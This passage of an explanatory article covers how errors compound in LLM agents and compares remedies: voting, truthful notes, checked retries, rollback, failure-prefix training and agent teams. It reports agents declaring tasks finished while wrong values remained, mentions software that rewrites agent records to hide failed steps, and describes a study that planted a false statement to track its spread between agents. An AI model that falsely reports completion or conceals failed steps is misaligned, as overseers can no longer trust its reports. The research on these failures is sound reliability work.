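Increasing the required vote lead, k, from 6 to 8 takes a third more votes and raises the success rate from 15 to 98 percent. Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong move about nine times less likely, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

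MAKER needed only k = 3 because gpt-4.1-mini made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. Most moves took three votes, so the run cost about three times as much as sampling each move once.

The method depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 50 moves and p were 0.9, only about 0.5 percent of replies would have every move right, and the software would have to sample a great many before one answer had a clear lead. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this would cost more than 100 times as much as making one move per call.

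The researchers also supplied the strategy, and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle, so the experiment tests whether a model can carry out instructions reliably, not whether it can plan. Many agent tasks don't divide into steps whose answers software can compare exactly. Voting also can't repair a mistake it has already accepted, since the next prompt states the resulting position as fact. But MAKER's short prompts, like Sinha and colleagues' sliding window, keep the history of past mistakes out of the model's context.

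### When the votes are wrong together

The formula assumes that votes are independent and that p is above one half at every step. When p is 0.4, the right answer wins less often as k rises, from 40 percent of the time at k = 1 to 23 percent at k = 3 and 4 percent at k = 8. One such step would cut the success rate of the million-step run at k = 8 from 98 percent to about 4 percent.

MAKER came close to this on one step, move 10,241, which needed 18 votes when most moves needed three. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk. They also found that the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. To reduce these shared errors, MAKER discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about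 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, the result of n votes is only as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ = 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. Majority voting still converges on the truth if the shared influences never make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. If they do, extra votes only make the wrong result more certain.

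Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two Qwen3 models answer 1,171 problems eight times each, with thinking on and off. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match was higher with thinking in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one mathematics test, it rose from 30 to 49 percent.

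This didn't make voting less useful overall, because the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. On the same mathematics test, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by signs of the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test clearly beat a plain majority.

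Althoubi's votes were on complete answers to hard problems, whereas MAKER's were on single moves by a model that doesn't reason at length. Althoubi's result is therefore a reason to measure shared errors before relying on the formula, but it doesn't show that voting on small steps fails. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't skew every vote.

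### A clean record of a wrong world

Self-conditioning seems to be a good reason to remove mistakes from an agent's record. Some software already rewrites records, either to save space or to hide a failed step. But removing a mistake from the record would not undo its effects, so the Lisbon traveller would still have a ticket for March.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how the record of an agent's earlier steps affects recovery from an error. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of planning tasks in which an agent looks up information and fills slots, such as the meals in a weekly plan. They collected 319 moments at which an agent had just entered a wrong value or had entered one earlier. Either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over at each moment and continued for up to 24 steps. The wrong value was always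 still in the plan at the takeover, and only the record of earlier steps differed. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots that held the right value at the end.

| What the new agent read | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original record, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The original record and a truthful note | 65.8% |
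| A record rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15 points over the empty note, but rewriting the record lowered it by 6 points compared with leaving the mistake visible. Both versions contained the same right value, so simple copying of visible values would not explain the difference. The note also identified the mistake and made clear that the plan was still wrong, whereas the rewritten record included the value in an action the agent had supposedly completed.

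An agent that reads that a slot is finished has little reason to return to it, which could explain part of the loss. But about two thirds of the loss came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. Nearly 12 of the 15 points gained from the note came from the slot it named.

Real software rarely has the right value, so the 15-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. In a separate experiment, a message that identified the mistake without giving the right value had no clear effect. The note also came from the user, while the rewritten value appeared in the agent's own action, and models may give more weight to errors that a user points out, as Tsui found. The 6-point loss is more relevant to existing systems, because software that tidies up a record can cause it without having the right answers.

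Agents also produce such mismatches on their own. In the earlier runs that supplied the 319 moments, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of these cases, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as entered.

### True and false receipts

Pakhomov and colleagues then varied the actual state of the environment as well as the record of it. In AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, they stopped an agent just after it changed a database. They restored the database with or without the change, and gave the next agent a receipt (the tool's reply to the earlier action) reporting either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from all four combinations in 65 tasks, for 1,040 runs in total. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

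| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. The same success report therefore helped or harmed depending on whether it matched the database. After a false report of failure, agents sometimes repeated an action that had already worked. In tasks where the action added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 percent of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4 percent after a true report of success.

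The receipts differed in the information they gave as well as in whether they were true. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while some success messages included useful details such as the identifier of a sent email. The researchers repeated the test with six more models, for a total of eight. Six of the eight showed the pattern at the study's strict statistical threshold, while GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect even at the usual threshold. When the researchers varied the record and the world independently in AgentCE-Bench, the interaction was only 4 points, compared with 27 in AppWorld, so its size depends heavily on the task.

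### Checking before trying again

False failures are common in ordinary software. A server may carry out a request but reply too late, so the agent sees a timeout. If the agent retries immediately, it may send a second email or make a second payment.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a small program that sits between an agent and its tools. When it is unclear whether a failed call took effect, the program checks the world state and repeats the call only if it did not. It also attaches an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt so that the receiving system can ignore repeats.

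The study tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs in each condition. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. Timeouts occurred on 5 percent of calls at the low fault level and 35 percent at the high one.

| Fault level | Success, retrying at once | Success, checking first | Runs with duplicates, retrying at once | Runs with duplicates, checking first |
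|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |

In the other task, recording an invoice, nearly every run succeeded whether or not the agent checked first. But checking first reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 76 to 20 percent at the high fault level. The success rate alone would have shown almost none of this improvement.

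It's less clear how much the check contributed. The comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out the idempotency key, so the two conditions differed in several ways. In a separate test on the customer task, meant to isolate the parts, success was about 58 percent with immediate retries, 80 percent with a check and no retry, and 72 percent with a check followed by a retry if necessary. Retrying seems to have added nothing to the check, perhaps because each new call can fail in new ways.

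The samples were small, and the reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in only four of the six conditions, although Mansoor and colleagues describe it as significant in all of them. The success score also can't have counted every duplicate as a failure, since the agent that checked first had duplicates in 20 percent of its high-fault runs and still scored 100 percent. Checking usually adds only one read after an unclear failure. But someone has to write a check for each kind of action, and it has to cover the whole intended result, because a check that only looks for an invoice record will accept one with the wrong amount.

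### Going back to an earlier state

Rollback removes an error from the record and the world state. The software saves checkpoints during a run. When something goes wrong, it restores the latest good checkpoint and lets the agent try again.

The earlier agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 completes 13 percent of 200-step tasks without repairs. If it restarted from the beginning after every failed run, it would need about 1,500 steps on average to succeed once. If the software instead checked the work every 10 steps and restored the last checkpoint when it found an error, the agent would need about 221 steps on average, because each block of 10 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the check missed one faulty block in ten, 81 percent of runs would still succeed.

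The calculation assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first. An agent that returns to the same state without remembering what went wrong may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the record and the environment together but keeps information from earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) takes a similar approach. On tasks with files, its software deletes files created since the checkpoint and restores any that the agent has changed. By restoring the record and the environment together, both systems avoid the mismatch that Pakhomov and colleagues created.

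Restoring a checkpoint can't undo an action that has already reached an outside system, such as a sent email, and the restored record no longer shows that the action happened. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. After the restore, the model writes a new reference number for the same payment, and the bank accepts it as a second transaction. An idempotency key based on the content of the request would not prevent the duplicate, because the new reference number changes that content. The paper surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed that a repeated tool call would take effect only once.

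*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends keeping a separate log of irreversible actions. If an agent was restored to an earlier state and tried to repeat one of these actions, the software would return the logged result instead of sending the request again. This would prevent a duplicate payment, for example, but wouldn't reverse a mistaken one. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback.

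### Practising from a bad start

Training can also make a model better at recovering from errors. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a model practise on the beginnings of its own failed solutions. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. It was right between 121 and 127 times on each of 2,147 problems.

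Ordinary reinforcement learning gains little from problems the model almost always solves, because it learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them are right, there is nothing to compare. In one study, researchers took one wrong solution to each such problem and cut it off at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to finish these partial solutions.

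Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent, compared with 40.7 percent after ordinary training on the same problems. Training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems gave 44.0 percent, so the higher average alone doesn't show that the model had learned to recover from mistakes.

A test on 131 problems provides better evidence. Each model was given the first 30 percent of one of its own solutions, either wrong or right, and continued from there.

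| Training | From the beginning | After a wrong start | After a right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| New medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

A wrong start lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points before the extra training on failed beginnings and by 6.5 points afterwards. Training on medium-difficulty problems made the model more accurate overall but increased the drop to 17 points. Practice on failed beginnings therefore seems to have taught the model something specific about recovery.

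The model also gained less from a correct start, 12 points instead of 20. It had become less dependent on the record, whether good or bad. Cheng and colleagues saw the same side effect when they trained a model to start again after finding a mistake in a draft. Lower sensitivity damps errors, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with coarse rounding, but an agent that relies less on its record may also abandon sound work.

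Finding the failures took 960,000 sampled solutions, and choosing where to cut them took more. Cutting every wrong solution at the same fraction of its length avoided the extra sampling and still gave average accuracies of 43.9 to 44.3 percent. The method adds no computation when the model runs. The results come from one small model working on mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

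Agents working in a team could catch one another's mistakes or spread them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the software joined their results without comparing them or holding a vote. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, members debated with one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and discussion among members.

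The best-known result is an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Under the paper's definitions, these factors estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They don't compare how often teams and single agents fail, although the paper's introduction describes the result as mistakes cascading to the final output.

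The paper's success rates allow that comparison. The third column below divides each failure rate by the single agent's.

| Organisation | Success | Failures relative to one agent | Published amplification factor | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
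| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Independent teams failed about 18 percent more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. A factor of 17 was impossible because single agents failed 53 percent of the time, so even a team that always failed would have failed only 1.9 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that, even when failures are rare, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent if their errors are independent and any one error ruins the result. A factor of 17.2 would therefore take at least 18 agents, and the main experiments used no more than four.

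Checking may still explain why centralised teams did better than independent ones. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, the published amplification factor was not significantly related to success. Agents in teams also had to share a fixed budget, so each could do less work.

Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can research different questions at the same time, a centralised team raised success from 35 to 63 percent. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks in which each step depends on the one before, a centralised team lowered success from 57 to 28 percent, and an independent team reached 17 percent. When agents split up a chain of dependent steps, they have to pass the state along in messages, which gives them more chances to get it wrong.

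How an error spreads also depends on which agents receive messages from which others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and tracked how many others adopted it. In a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. Agents were more likely to accept it when several others sent it to them at once. If each message has a 30 percent chance of persuading an agent, three messages together have a 66 percent chance, even though all three trace back to the same source. In REPA's terms, every extra route adds to the error that arrives.

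### What each method costs

The gains below are measured in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The rollback figures come from the calculation above, and the others come from experiments.

| Method | Extra cost | Gain | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on each move | About three samples per move | A million moves without a mistake | Small steps, mostly independent errors |
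| Truthful note | One message | Recovery up from 51% to 66% | Knowing the right value |
| Checking before a retry | Usually one read per unclear failure | Runs with duplicates down from 72% to 20% | A reliable check for each action |
| Rollback every 10 steps | About 10% more steps, plus the checks | Success up from 13% to 81% | No outside effects |
| Training on failed beginnings | About a million sampled solutions, plus training | Accuracy up from 40.6% to 44.5% | Answers a program can check |
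| Centralised team | Nearly four times as many turns | None on average, 28 points on finance | A task that divides into parts |

The most efficient method also depends on the cause of the error. If an agent misreads a date at random, a vote among three samples will probably catch the mistake. If the model usually misreads 03/06/2027 as 6 March, a vote among a hundred samples will still give the wrong date, and checking the conference website once is more likely to correct it.
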